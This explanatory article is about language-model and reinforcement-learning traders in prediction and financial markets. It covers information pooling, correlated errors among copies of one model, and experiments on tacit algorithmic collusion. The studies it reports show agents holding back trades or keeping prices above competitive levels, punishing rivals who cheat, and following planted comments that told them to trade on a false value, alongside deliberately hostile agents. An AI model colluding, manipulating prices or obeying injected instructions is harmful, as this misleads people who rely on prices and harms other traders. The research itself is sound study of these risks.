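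Human markets also pool information unreliably. In one of the first laboratory studies of the question, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder (1988) found that markets succeeded in some settings, such as when people could trade a separate contract for every possible state of the world, but not in others. In *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) analyzed 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. In *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2022) report a case in which prices had no correlation with the asset's true value.

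Language-model traders therefore don't have to pool information very well to match people. But these studies used different assets, trading rules and measures of success, so they can't show which group is better.

### Too stubborn to trade

The LMSR always offers an immediate trade, so haggling can't explain the failures in Galanis's markets. But haggling can be a serious problem on an order book. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, using language models instead of people.

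Struski and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a market where eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade an unnamed good. Each buyer has a maximum price and each seller a minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and nobody knows anyone else's limit. Supply equals demand at $2, with six trades. The market runs for five rounds, and each trader can trade once per round. The software picks a trader at random, up to 300 times a round, to make an offer or accept one. They ran the market ten times with each model.

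In Smith's experiment, trades were typically 11.8 percent away from the $2 price in the first round and 3.5 percent away in the fifth. With GPT-5.4 mini, the distance fell from 27.6 to 11.7 percent. With GPT-5.4, it was still 15.6 percent in the fifth round, and with Gemini it was 28.1 percent, higher than at the start. GPT-5.4 mini also captured 91 percent of the possible gains from trade by the end, while GPT-5.4 never captured more than 67 percent.

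GPT-5.4 did badly because it bargained too hard. Its agents usually improved the best offer by one cent and waited until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed before trading. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes about 100 improved offers, so a round could easily end after two or three trades. A higher limit on turns might have allowed more trades, but slow convergence is still a problem when people need the price by a certain date.

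The smallest model may have done best by chance, since the experiment wasn't designed to test model size. Smith's figures also come from a single session, although decades of later experiments with people support his finding. Still, Gode and Sunder's random bidding programs had captured most of the gains from trade in similar markets, which suggests that the language models' problem wasn't a lack of intelligence. Their prompt included an instruction to maximize profit but no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. A different prompt might fix much of the problem.

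### From puzzles to real questions

Newer models have since replaced all the models in these experiments. The April models did much better than the January ones in the easy version, and later models may well solve the very hard version. The results are therefore better evidence about where pooling is difficult than about what current agents can do.

Galanis's markets also differ from real ones in ways that could make pooling information easier or harder. The three agents receive facts that are certainly true, and they know exactly who knows what. Traders on Polymarket have to guess whether an order came from an expert, a gambler or a bot, which makes inference harder. But a real market has many more traders, and a single trader who understands the situation and has enough money can correct the price. Most of Galanis's teams were also three copies of the same model, which may have shared blind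 spots.

Many real questions are probably closer to the easy version than to the very hard one. A strong poll, a large donation and a good debate each make a candidate's victory more likely, so each trader can push the price in the direction of her own news without working out what everyone else knows. Ostrovsky showed that a contract is separable if its value rises with the sum of the traders' signals.

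When facts interact in more complicated ways, a sponsor could open a contract on each fact as well as on the final question. In the very hard version, agent 1 would push the prices of B and C to 1, agent 2 would do the same for A, and anyone could then work out the answer from the prices. The sponsor would have to know which facts matter and subsidize a market in each. This becomes impractical if the sponsor needs a contract for every combination of facts. Chen and colleagues point out that a US presidential election has more than 2^50 (over a quadrillion) possible combinations of state results.

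## What happens when many traders run the same model?

Most of the teams in Galanis's markets were three copies of one model. Public markets could become similar, since the agents Robinhood offers its millions of users run on models from two companies. Averaging many forecasts usually helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a crowd of them may forecast little better than one copy. Identical learning programs may also collude more easily, but shared mistakes are a problem even when every agent trades honestly.

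### Counting independent forecasters

Averaging two forecasts cancels their errors if one is 10 points too high and the other is 10 points too low, but not if both are 10 points too high. Error correlation, r, measures how strongly forecasters' errors coincide, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if they always occur together.

Suppose N forecasters each have an error variance of σ², their errors average zero, and every pair has the same correlation r. Squaring the sum of their errors gives N terms that average σ² and N(N − 1) cross terms that average rσ². Dividing by N² gives the error variance of their average forecast:

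variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

M independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For ten agents with r = 0.70, the effective number is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, it approaches 1/r, which is 1.43 here, so even a million such agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. If each agent typically misses by 20 points, the average of ten independent agents would miss by about 6, and the average of ten with r = 0.70 by about 17. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that such ceilings "tend to be remarkably low."

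The formula is only a rough guide to how a market will behave, because it describes a simple average, while a market gives more weight to traders who bet more.

### A market of ten copies

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, trade in an LMSR market with b = 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, and each had one right answer and one wrong one. The agents traded one at a time for three rounds per question. Each started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions.

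An agent saw the prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the answer's price, the software spent a share of the agent's money equal to the difference. An agent that was 95 percent sure of an answer priced at 50 cents would spend 45 percent of its money.

The ten-agent market favored the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, while one agent answering alone was right 70.2 percent of the time. The difference could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap and other runs of the same market scored 68.0 and 70.4 percent. But if ten agents were each right 70 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote, with ties broken by a coin toss, would be right about 90 percent of the time.

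Errors by agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.70. Accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 percent with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents, and the effective number of independent agents stayed below 1.5.

The price can still look convincing. Under this betting rule, ten agents with $100 each who are all 95 percent sure of an answer would push its price from 0.50 to about 0.90 in one round, whether or not they are right. The agents in the experiment were nearly always at least 90 percent confident.

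The problem may be smaller in real markets than in this experiment, which used Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. The experiment also used a quiz about misconceptions, where models trained on human writing are most likely to share mistakes. The agents did no research and had no private information. The betting rule was crude, because an agent that had won enough money could push the price well past its own belief.

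### Before and after preference training

Copies of a model give different answers only because the model picks its words partly at random. Begin and colleagues argue that preference training reduces this variety. In preference training, a company shows people or another model pairs of answers to the same question, records which answer they prefer, and adjusts its model to make the preferred answer more likely.

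The same models had a higher error correlation (r) after this training than before it. In Tulu 3, a family of openly available models, r rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In a pair of Princeton models, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64. But the Princeton model from before the training was right only 54.3 percent of the time, and a model that is mostly guessing will have a low error correlation anyway.

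This is good evidence that preference training makes copies more alike, but not that it makes their forecasts worse. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 67.9 to 78.1 percent over the same step. If a model always gave its best answer, its copies would agree perfectly and running more than one would add nothing, but that answer might still be better than the average of many erratic ones.

### Hostile agents and debate

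Begin and colleagues also replaced some honest agents with hostile ones prompted to identify the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate in which the agents gave their reasons, read one another's, and answered again.

| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
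| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

(The 67.6 percent in the top row is also the paper's figure for ten honest agents, so one of the two may be mislabeled.)

Debate did better than the market until hostile agents were in the majority. The market then held up better, probably because a hostile agent that bets on a wrong answer loses money and has less to bet on the next question. Debate has no similar penalty for arguing for a wrong answer.

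In another test, the software used the answer key to make hostile agents skip a trade whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. With two honest agents and eight hostile ones, accuracy rose from 55.2 to 77.2 percent. The paper concludes that the market deters attackers because overturning a price that strongly favors one answer is expensive, but the agents in this test didn't decide to stay out themselves.

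The rule may also have made the hostile agents useful. When the model's answer is wrong, a hostile agent bets against it and so supports the right one. The rule allows these bets until the right answer is well ahead, then keeps the agent from doing harm. That could explain why this market was more accurate than one with no hostile agents.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using several companies' models helps, but only up to a point. Begin and colleagues gave the quiz to four small models from different developers. The errors of two runs had an average correlation of 0.68 when the runs used the same model and 0.40 when they used different models. If a huge crowd of agents splits evenly between two such models, half of all pairs share a model, so the average correlation is 0.54 and the crowd is equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters. An even split among four models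 would raise that to about 2.1.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors across several hundred models. On a multiple-choice test that 71 models took, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another test, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. These percentages are not values of r, so they can't go into the formula. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.

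A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three models to judge how prediction markets should settle. Voting improved accuracy by about one percentage point, but the gain would have been about nine points if the models' errors had been independent.

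*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of people in a crowd. But the 0.77 probably overstates how many avoidable mistakes the models share, because Spiro defines an error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which includes unforeseeable luck. For example, two forecasters who both correctly give every flip of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads would have an error correlation of 1 without having made a mistake.

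Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including several of the strongest from mid-2026, on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations, though this was only 17 problems.

### Making the agents differ

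The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, r fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed. At 1.5, r fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9 percent. In a ten-agent market, giving each agent a different temperature cut r from 0.60 to 0.45, while accuracy fell from 70.4 to 66.0 percent.

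Assigning the agents roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut r to 0.44. Accuracy rose to 73.2 percent, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Roles add almost nothing to the cost of running the agents, but they may not work on other tasks. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies of a model different strategies for solving competition mathematics problems and found that this didn't help.

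Mixing two model families reduced r the most, to about 0.40, but requires running a second model. Begin and colleagues didn't report whether the mixed market was more accurate. An identity that Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use shows when it should be:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average forecast

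If two agents forecast 60 and 80 percent and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 70 percent has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 comes from their disagreement. Adding an agent that disagrees with the others therefore improves the average forecast only if it increases disagreement by more than it increases the average error.

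Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team included four of the models. Grok 4 was third best on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar to each other. The researchers chose and scored the team on the same questions, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

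In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) trained a formula to weight 15 models and tested it on 94 later questions from Manifold. The formula gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to the most accurate ones. Its Brier score was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a plain average. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, so the weighted forecast was only slightly better than that baseline, and the plain average was worse. The models couldn't search the web, which probably explains much of the poor performance.

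Giving agents different evidence may help as much as giving them different models. According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), agents herd less when each one receives its own set of evidence. A company's agent that trades on confidential sales records would therefore add information to a market even if every other trader ran the same model.

### What agreement is worth

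When traders run the same model, their agreement may be one opinion counted many times. In the earlier market-maker example, one purchase raised the estimated probability from 50 to 60 percent. Ten purchases from independent traders would raise it to 98 percent. If all ten came from copies of one program reacting to the same news story, they would contain no more information than one purchase, and the estimate should stay at 60 percent. Polymarket's public records would show ten wallets in both cases. Begin and colleagues suggest that exchanges monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider making traders disclose their models.

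Copies of the same model do limited harm if each stops buying when the price reaches its own estimate, because the price ends up at one agent's forecast. But if each copy treats the others' purchases as new evidence and raises its estimate, the price climbs higher than the evidence justifies.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, on live forecasts of all 104 matches in the men's soccer tournament. The four picked the same result in 92 percent of matches. Those unanimous picks were right about two-thirds of the time, no better than one model's picks alone. On a yes-or-no question, four independent forecasters who are each right two-thirds of the time would be right 94 percent of the time when they all agreed.

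The models could search the web, and their forecasts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting odds. Their agreement with the odds was therefore not independent evidence that the odds were accurate.

Shared news can matter more than a shared model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in an asset and gave the agents an estimate of its value. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced noise traders. The study then added eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models traded, the average price error reached five to seven times that of a market with only noise traders. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily they follow instructions. In a real market, traders who recognized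 that the comments were wrong could profit by betting against the crowd, if they had enough money.

Traders who consult the same chatbot could also come to share its errors. Spiro checked 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no clear sign that people's forecasts had moved toward the models' errors. However, the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

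AI forecasts can add information to a human market if the agents don't start from its price. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) hid the prices of 150 Kalshi markets from ten models. The size of the models' errors had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's. Just after the markets opened, four of the ten models were more accurate than the price, and the best had a Brier score about 17 percent lower. By the end, the price was more accurate than all ten.

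## Can learning algorithms hold back their trading together, and what does that do to prices?

A price can also be inaccurate because informed traders don't trade enough. Two informed traders can both earn more if they both place smaller orders, since each one's purchases raise the price the other pays. Either could then earn even more by placing a larger order, so we would expect them to hold back together only if something stops them from competing. In simulations, simple learning programs have ended up holding back without any agreement or communication, which left prices further from the true value.

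### Two traders in the Kyle model

Kyle's model, in which the market maker sees only the total flow of orders, gives a way to calculate the cost. Let v be how far an asset's value lies above or below its average. Each informed trader i knows v and orders x_i units, and noise traders order u units for reasons unrelated to v. (Sales count as negative orders.) The market maker sets p, the price's distance from the same average, in proportion to the total:

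p = λ × (x_1 + x_2 + u)

profit of trader i = (v − p) × x_i

Here λ (lambda) is the price impact, the amount by which one more unit ordered moves the price.

Suppose v and u each have mean 0 and variance 1. Trader 1 expects a profit of (v − λx_1 − λx_2) × x_1, which is highest when x_1 = (v − λx_2)/(2λ). If both traders follow this rule, each orders v/(3λ). The market maker wants the price to be the best estimate of the value given the order flow, which requires a λ of about 0.47, so each trader orders about 0.71v.

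A cartel (a group that maximizes its joint profit) would order only v/(2λ) in total. If the market maker keeps using the same λ, each member orders 0.53 units per unit of v and earns 9/8 of the competitive profit. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses the competitive and cartel cases as benchmarks for trading programs.

| | Competition | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Order per trader, per unit of v | 0.71 | 0.53 |
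| Expected profit per trader | 0.236 | 0.265 |
| Average price move, as a share of v | 67% | 50% |
| Uncertainty about v that order flow can remove | 67% | 53% |

The last row is calculated from B, where the informed orders add up to B × v. Someone who sees the total order flow can remove B²/(B² + 1) of the uncertainty about v. B is 1.41 in competition and 1.06 in the cartel.

A market maker would eventually notice the change in order flow and re-estimate λ. The cartel's profits would then be only about 6 percent above the competitive level, and order flow would remove half of the uncertainty, the same as with a single informed trader. With n competing traders, order flow would remove n/(n + 1) of the uncertainty, so it would remove 90 percent with nine competitors but still only half with a cartel of nine.

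Each member of the cartel has a reason to cheat. If trader 2 keeps ordering 0.53, trader 1 does best by ordering 0.80, which raises trader 1's expected profit from 0.265 to 0.298 and lowers trader 2's to 0.199. When the same traders meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can make cheating unprofitable.

### A market for Q-learners

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether Q-learning programs would reach this kind of outcome by themselves. They extended Kyle's model in three ways. First, the same informed traders meet repeatedly, each period trading a new asset that expires when the period ends. Second, the market includes investors who ignore news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. Third, the market maker tries to avoid holding a large inventory and to keep the price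 close to the asset's value.

The number of investors who ignore news determines how the market maker sets the price. If there are few, the market maker has to infer the asset's value from the order flow, as in Kyle's original model. If there are many, they absorb most of the informed traders' orders, and the market maker sets whatever price balances buyers and sellers. Dou and colleagues call such prices inefficient because they don't fully reflect the information in the orders.

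In the main experiments, two programs trade against each other. Each knows the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, but not the other program's orders. With 10 possible values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, each program has to fill in a table of 46,500 cells. Both learn slowly (α = 0.01) and give heavy weight to future profits (a discount factor of 0.95). They start by trading at random and gradually shift to the orders that have worked best. The researchers ran each market 1,000 times and stopped each run once neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

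They compared two levels of noise in markets with many investors who ignore news.

A typical noise order is less than a thousandth the size of a typical informed order in the low-noise market and roughly two-thirds the size in the high-noise market.

### What the programs earned, and what happened to prices

In the low-noise market, the two programs' profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. A perfect cartel's profits would have been 12.5 percent above that level, so the programs gained about three-quarters of the extra profit available from colluding. Each program earned an average of about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored news lost the combined 108. These investors would have lost roughly 98 even if the programs had competed, so most of their loss comes from trading against better-informed traders.

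In the high-noise market, each program again earned about 54. The investors who ignored news lost 88, and noise traders lost the other 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases.

Dou and colleagues found that more collusion made prices less informative, reduced liquidity and increased mispricing. They measure price informativeness by comparing the variance of informed orders with the variance of noise orders. Liquidity is higher when an extra noise order has less effect on the market maker's inventory. Mispricing is the average gap between the price and the value.

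Suppose, in the two-trader formulas, that the asset's average value is 50 cents and it is really worth 80. In a market with many investors who ignore news, two competitors would move the price to about 70 cents on average, and a perfect cartel would move it to 65. Traders who closed three-quarters of the gap between competitive and cartel profits would move it to about 67.5 cents. Competition already leaves the price 10 cents too low, and this would increase the mispricing by about a quarter.

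Someone who knew how much the traders were holding back could undo most of this error by scaling the price up. By the same formulas, order flow in the high-noise market could still remove about 88 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 91 percent when the traders compete. The error mainly harms people who take the price at face value, as readers of prediction markets usually do.

### Punishment triggered by the price

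When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, the programs learned to punish each other. Edward Green and Robert Porter described this kind of strategy in 1984. In it, firms hold back as long as the price stays within the range they would expect if everyone held back. If the price leaves that range, they compete hard for a while, which makes cheating costly even though nobody can see who cheated.

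Q-learning programs don't reason about cheating, but Dou and colleagues explain how they can arrive at much the same behavior:

1. While both programs trade mostly at random, large orders earn more than small ones, so the programs come to favor them.
2. As random trading fades, both programs place large orders at the same time. Prices respond strongly to the asset's value, profits fall, and the programs gradually lower their estimates of what large orders earn.
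3. After a period in which the price responded only moderately, small orders eventually look better. When both programs place them, the next price response is also moderate, so the same situation recurs and the profits reinforce the habit.
4. After a strong price response, large orders still look best. A program that breaks the pattern therefore sets off a round of aggressive trading.

The researchers tested this by adding an unexpected noise order to markets where learning had finished. An order equal to about 0.25 percent of a typical informed order had no effect on average. Orders of 2.5 to 15 percent of that size made both programs trade more aggressively in the next period, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. The increase in the next period was similar for all order sizes in this range.

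The researchers also forced one program to place a larger order for one period. That program earned more at first, but then both programs traded aggressively and their profits fell. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profits disappeared. This is strong evidence that the programs' reactions to past prices sustained their joint restraint.

Traders can punish cheating only if they can detect it from the price. Suppose the asset is worth one unit more than average. In the low-noise market, a trader who switches from the cartel's order to the competitive one buys about 167 units instead of 125, which is easy to detect because a typical noise order is 0.1 units. In the standard Kyle market with unit variances, the same switch is harder to detect because it adds only 0.18 units to the order flow, while noise typically contributes 1.

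Reducing the noise in the standard Kyle market wouldn't make cheating easier to detect, because the market maker would react more strongly to each order and informed traders would shrink their orders in proportion. Punishing cheating therefore requires inefficient prices as well as low noise.

### Losses that a program never revisits

When noise is high or prices are efficient, the programs hold back for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity." Large orders risk bigger random losses, and after such a loss, a program may stop placing them before it learns that they earn more on average.

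Suppose a small order reliably earns 8, while a large one earns either 60 or −40 with equal probability, for an average of 10. A program that ignores future periods has correctly estimated both averages. After each order, it moves its estimate for that order size a tenth of the way toward the result. If a large order loses 40, the estimate for large orders falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. The program now chooses the small order, and its estimate for large orders stays at 5 unless it happens to try one again.

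A lucky result has only a temporary effect. If the large order earns 60, the program's estimate of its value rises to 15 and the program keeps using it. Further results pull the estimate back toward 10, and sooner or later an unlucky one pushes it below 8. The program may then stop placing large orders for good. When both programs do this, they compete less and both earn more.

More noise makes the random losses larger, which strengthens this bias, but it also hides cheating, which weakens punishment. As noise increased in the simulations, the programs' extra profits therefore fell at first and then rose. In nearly all the markets, those profits depended on punishment when noise was low and on the learning bias when it was high.

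The researchers' other tests fit this explanation. When they forced one program to place a larger order in the high-noise market, that program earned more and its rival earned less, but the rival didn't react. Giving future profits more weight increased collusion in the low-noise market, where punishment matters, and made little difference in the high-noise one.

Tran and Yu found the same bias in a standard Kyle market, without the investors who ignore news. Their Q-learners' orders were 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. A program that cheated gained 23 percent of one period's competitive profit, and its rival never responded. Programs that gave no weight to the future, and so had no reason to avoid punishment, held back even more. When the noise was cut to a tenth, rivals responded a little, but cheating was still profitable.

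The bias disappeared when the programs updated their estimates for every order they could have placed, instead of only the one they placed. A real trading firm could profitably do something similar by estimating how its own orders move prices. Dou and colleagues reply that firms might avoid better software because their rivals would upgrade too, leaving everyone with lower profits. In one of their experiments, programs that could choose their own learning rates sometimes settled on cruder ones. But a firm usually can't see its rivals' software, so it would be hard to punish a rival for upgrading.

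### Is this collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behavior. Under their definition, traders collude when they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain in the short run by trading more aggressively at the others' expense.

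Brown has a point that the learning bias isn't tacit collusion in the sense of rivals holding back to avoid punishment, since no program is deterring another. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not count as collusion under the definition Calvano and co-authors used for pricing programs. The objection is weaker for the low-noise market, where the programs do retaliate and the extra profits depend on it. Informed traders also hold back in ordinary markets, as Brown's title suggests, but Dou and colleagues compare the programs with informed traders who compete.

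The distinction matters more to a regulator than to someone reading the price, because the price is too close to the average in both cases. Limiting a program's memory might prevent punishment, but Dou and colleagues warn that cruder learning could worsen the bias against large orders.

### More capable learners and shorter training

Q-learning is an old, simple method that needs an enormous amount of practice. Completing 20 million periods would take about 190 years if a new contract opened every five minutes. Dou and colleagues point out that firms train trading programs in simulated markets, where this isn't an obstacle. However, a program that learned to hold back against a simulated rival might not do so against a different program in a real market.

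Newer work applies more capable methods to trade execution, where two agents each have to sell a fixed number of shares by a deadline and every sale lowers the price for both. Each wants to sell before the other, but both would do better to sell at a steady pace. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, found that agents using neural networks stayed close to the competitive outcome when they saw only the current situation. They did better than that outcome much more often when they could also see recent prices and their own past trades.

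Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, then tested for punishment. Two agents, each with its own neural network, had to sell 100 shares over ten periods without seeing each other's trades. After 40,000 practice rounds, both agents' costs were below the competitive level in all ten runs, but above the costs of selling steadily.

The researchers trained a separate agent to find a profitable way to cheat, then forced one of the original agents to copy its first trade. The other original agent responded by selling faster over the next four periods, which lowered the price while the cheater still had shares to sell. In every run, the cheater lost more than it had gained. The punishment cost the agent that carried it out almost nothing on average.

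This answers the objection that only Q-learning produces such behavior, and it weakens the objection about training time. At one round every five minutes, 40,000 rounds would take less than five months. In a related setting where firms set product prices, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural-network methods learned to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs. But the execution experiment had almost no random price movement, so each agent could infer the other's trades from the price. The agents also had no private information. If informed traders slowed down in the same way, prices would reflect their information later.

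Most of these experiments also use near-identical programs. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that similarity helps programs collude but isn't necessary, and the researchers tested programs that learned at different rates. But two Q-learners with different settings are still much more alike than two firms' trading systems are likely to be.

### When market makers learn

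Learning market makers can keep spreads wide, as in the experiments by Colliard and co-authors, but the result depends on the goal their designers give them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) pitted a market maker that maximized its own profit against one that minimized its opponent's profit. The one that minimized its opponent's profit won much of the trading and narrowed average spreads. A firm would rarely choose that goal, because hurting a rival does little for the firm unless it also makes money.

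Market makers and their customers can also both benefit from a wrong price. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a market maker chooses how strongly purchases and sales move the price, while a trader chooses how much to buy or sell. Both own some of the asset and measure their wealth at its current price, so both gain on paper when the price rises. Suppose purchases and sales are equally common, but each purchase raises the price by 1 percent and each sale lowers it by only 0.5 percent. After 100 trades, the price will typically be about 28 percent too high. Foscari and colleagues prove that common learning methods can lead both sides to such an outcome without any punishment.

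This mechanism is less of a threat to prediction markets. A higher Yes price doesn't make traders as a group richer, because it lowers the value of the matching No contracts by the same amount. Settlement also limits how long the pricing error can last.

### Contracts that expire

The assets in Dou and colleagues' model expire after one period, much like Polymarket's 5- and 15-minute contracts on cryptocurrency prices. The same programs can meet in thousands of these contracts, which gives them time to learn and chances to retaliate. A contract on a single election offers fewer chances, although traders could still retaliate in other contracts or, as the execution agents did, before the contract settles.

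Collusion also generally weakened as Dou and colleagues increased the number of informed trading programs from two to nine. Popular contracts probably attract too many informed traders for collusion to last, but a contract on a drug trial or a company's product launch might have only two or three.

Gamblers add noise to prediction markets, which should make it harder for programs to use prices to punish rivals. On Polymarket, though, a program can see its rivals' trades directly, so noise would do little to prevent punishment unless traders used several wallets. None of these experiments tested a market with public trading records.

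The learning bias might be worse for event contracts than for the assets in these simulations. The simulated traders know exactly what the asset is worth, while an informed trader in a prediction market often knows only a probability. Someone who correctly buys a contract at 50 cents because it has a 70 percent chance of paying out will still lose the whole stake 30 percent of the time. A program that learns from its own profits could mistake this bad luck for a bad strategy even without noise traders.

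An LMSR market removes much of the reason to hold back. In Kyle's model, everyone trades at the same price, so a larger order makes every unit more expensive. In an LMSR market, buying more doesn't raise the cost of the units already bought. If b is 100 and two traders both know that an event will happen, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 earns them about $47 in total, while moving it almost to 1 earns about $69. Even a cartel would want to move the price all the way. Each trader also has a reason to hurry, because whoever trades first takes more of the profit.

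## Do language-model traders collude, and how can one tell?

Most of the evidence that language models collude comes from experiments in which they set product prices for simulated firms, not from trading. In several of these experiments, the models charged well above the competitive price. But when Tran and Yu tested what kept such prices high, they rarely found a rival that would punish a firm for cutting its price.

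### Learning to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard experiment. Two Q-learning programs sell competing products that each cost 1 to make. The cheaper product attracts more customers, but not all of them. Two competing firms would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93 for each. Each program is given only the two prices from the previous period and chooses among 15 possible prices.

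After training, which often took hundreds of thousands of periods, the programs earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit available from colluding. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for one period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other typically responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, and in most cases prices recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent, and such cuts were unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

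Language models can reach high prices without this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both firms for 300 periods in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The prompt told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that its rival was a program.

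The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. The first repeated that profit was the goal, and the second added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. Profits were close to a monopolist's with the first, and prices averaged 1.69 with the second. When the researchers tested GPT-5.2 with the first prompt in February 2026, it charged an average of 1.79.

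The agents' plans sometimes mentioned avoiding price wars. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding them, the agent's price rose by about 0.04. Agents also tended to charge less after a rival had charged less, which the researchers describe as consistent with rewards and punishments.

### Sellers who can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested a setting closer to a trading exchange. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In the basic version, every agent ran on GPT-4.1 and the sellers could message one another.

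| Version | Average trade price | Sellers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, mixed buyers | $91.44 | $603 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, mixed buyers | $88.63 | $536 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers, mixed buyers | $89.37 | $638 |
| Basic version with oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Basic version with pressure to earn | $96.26 | $378 |
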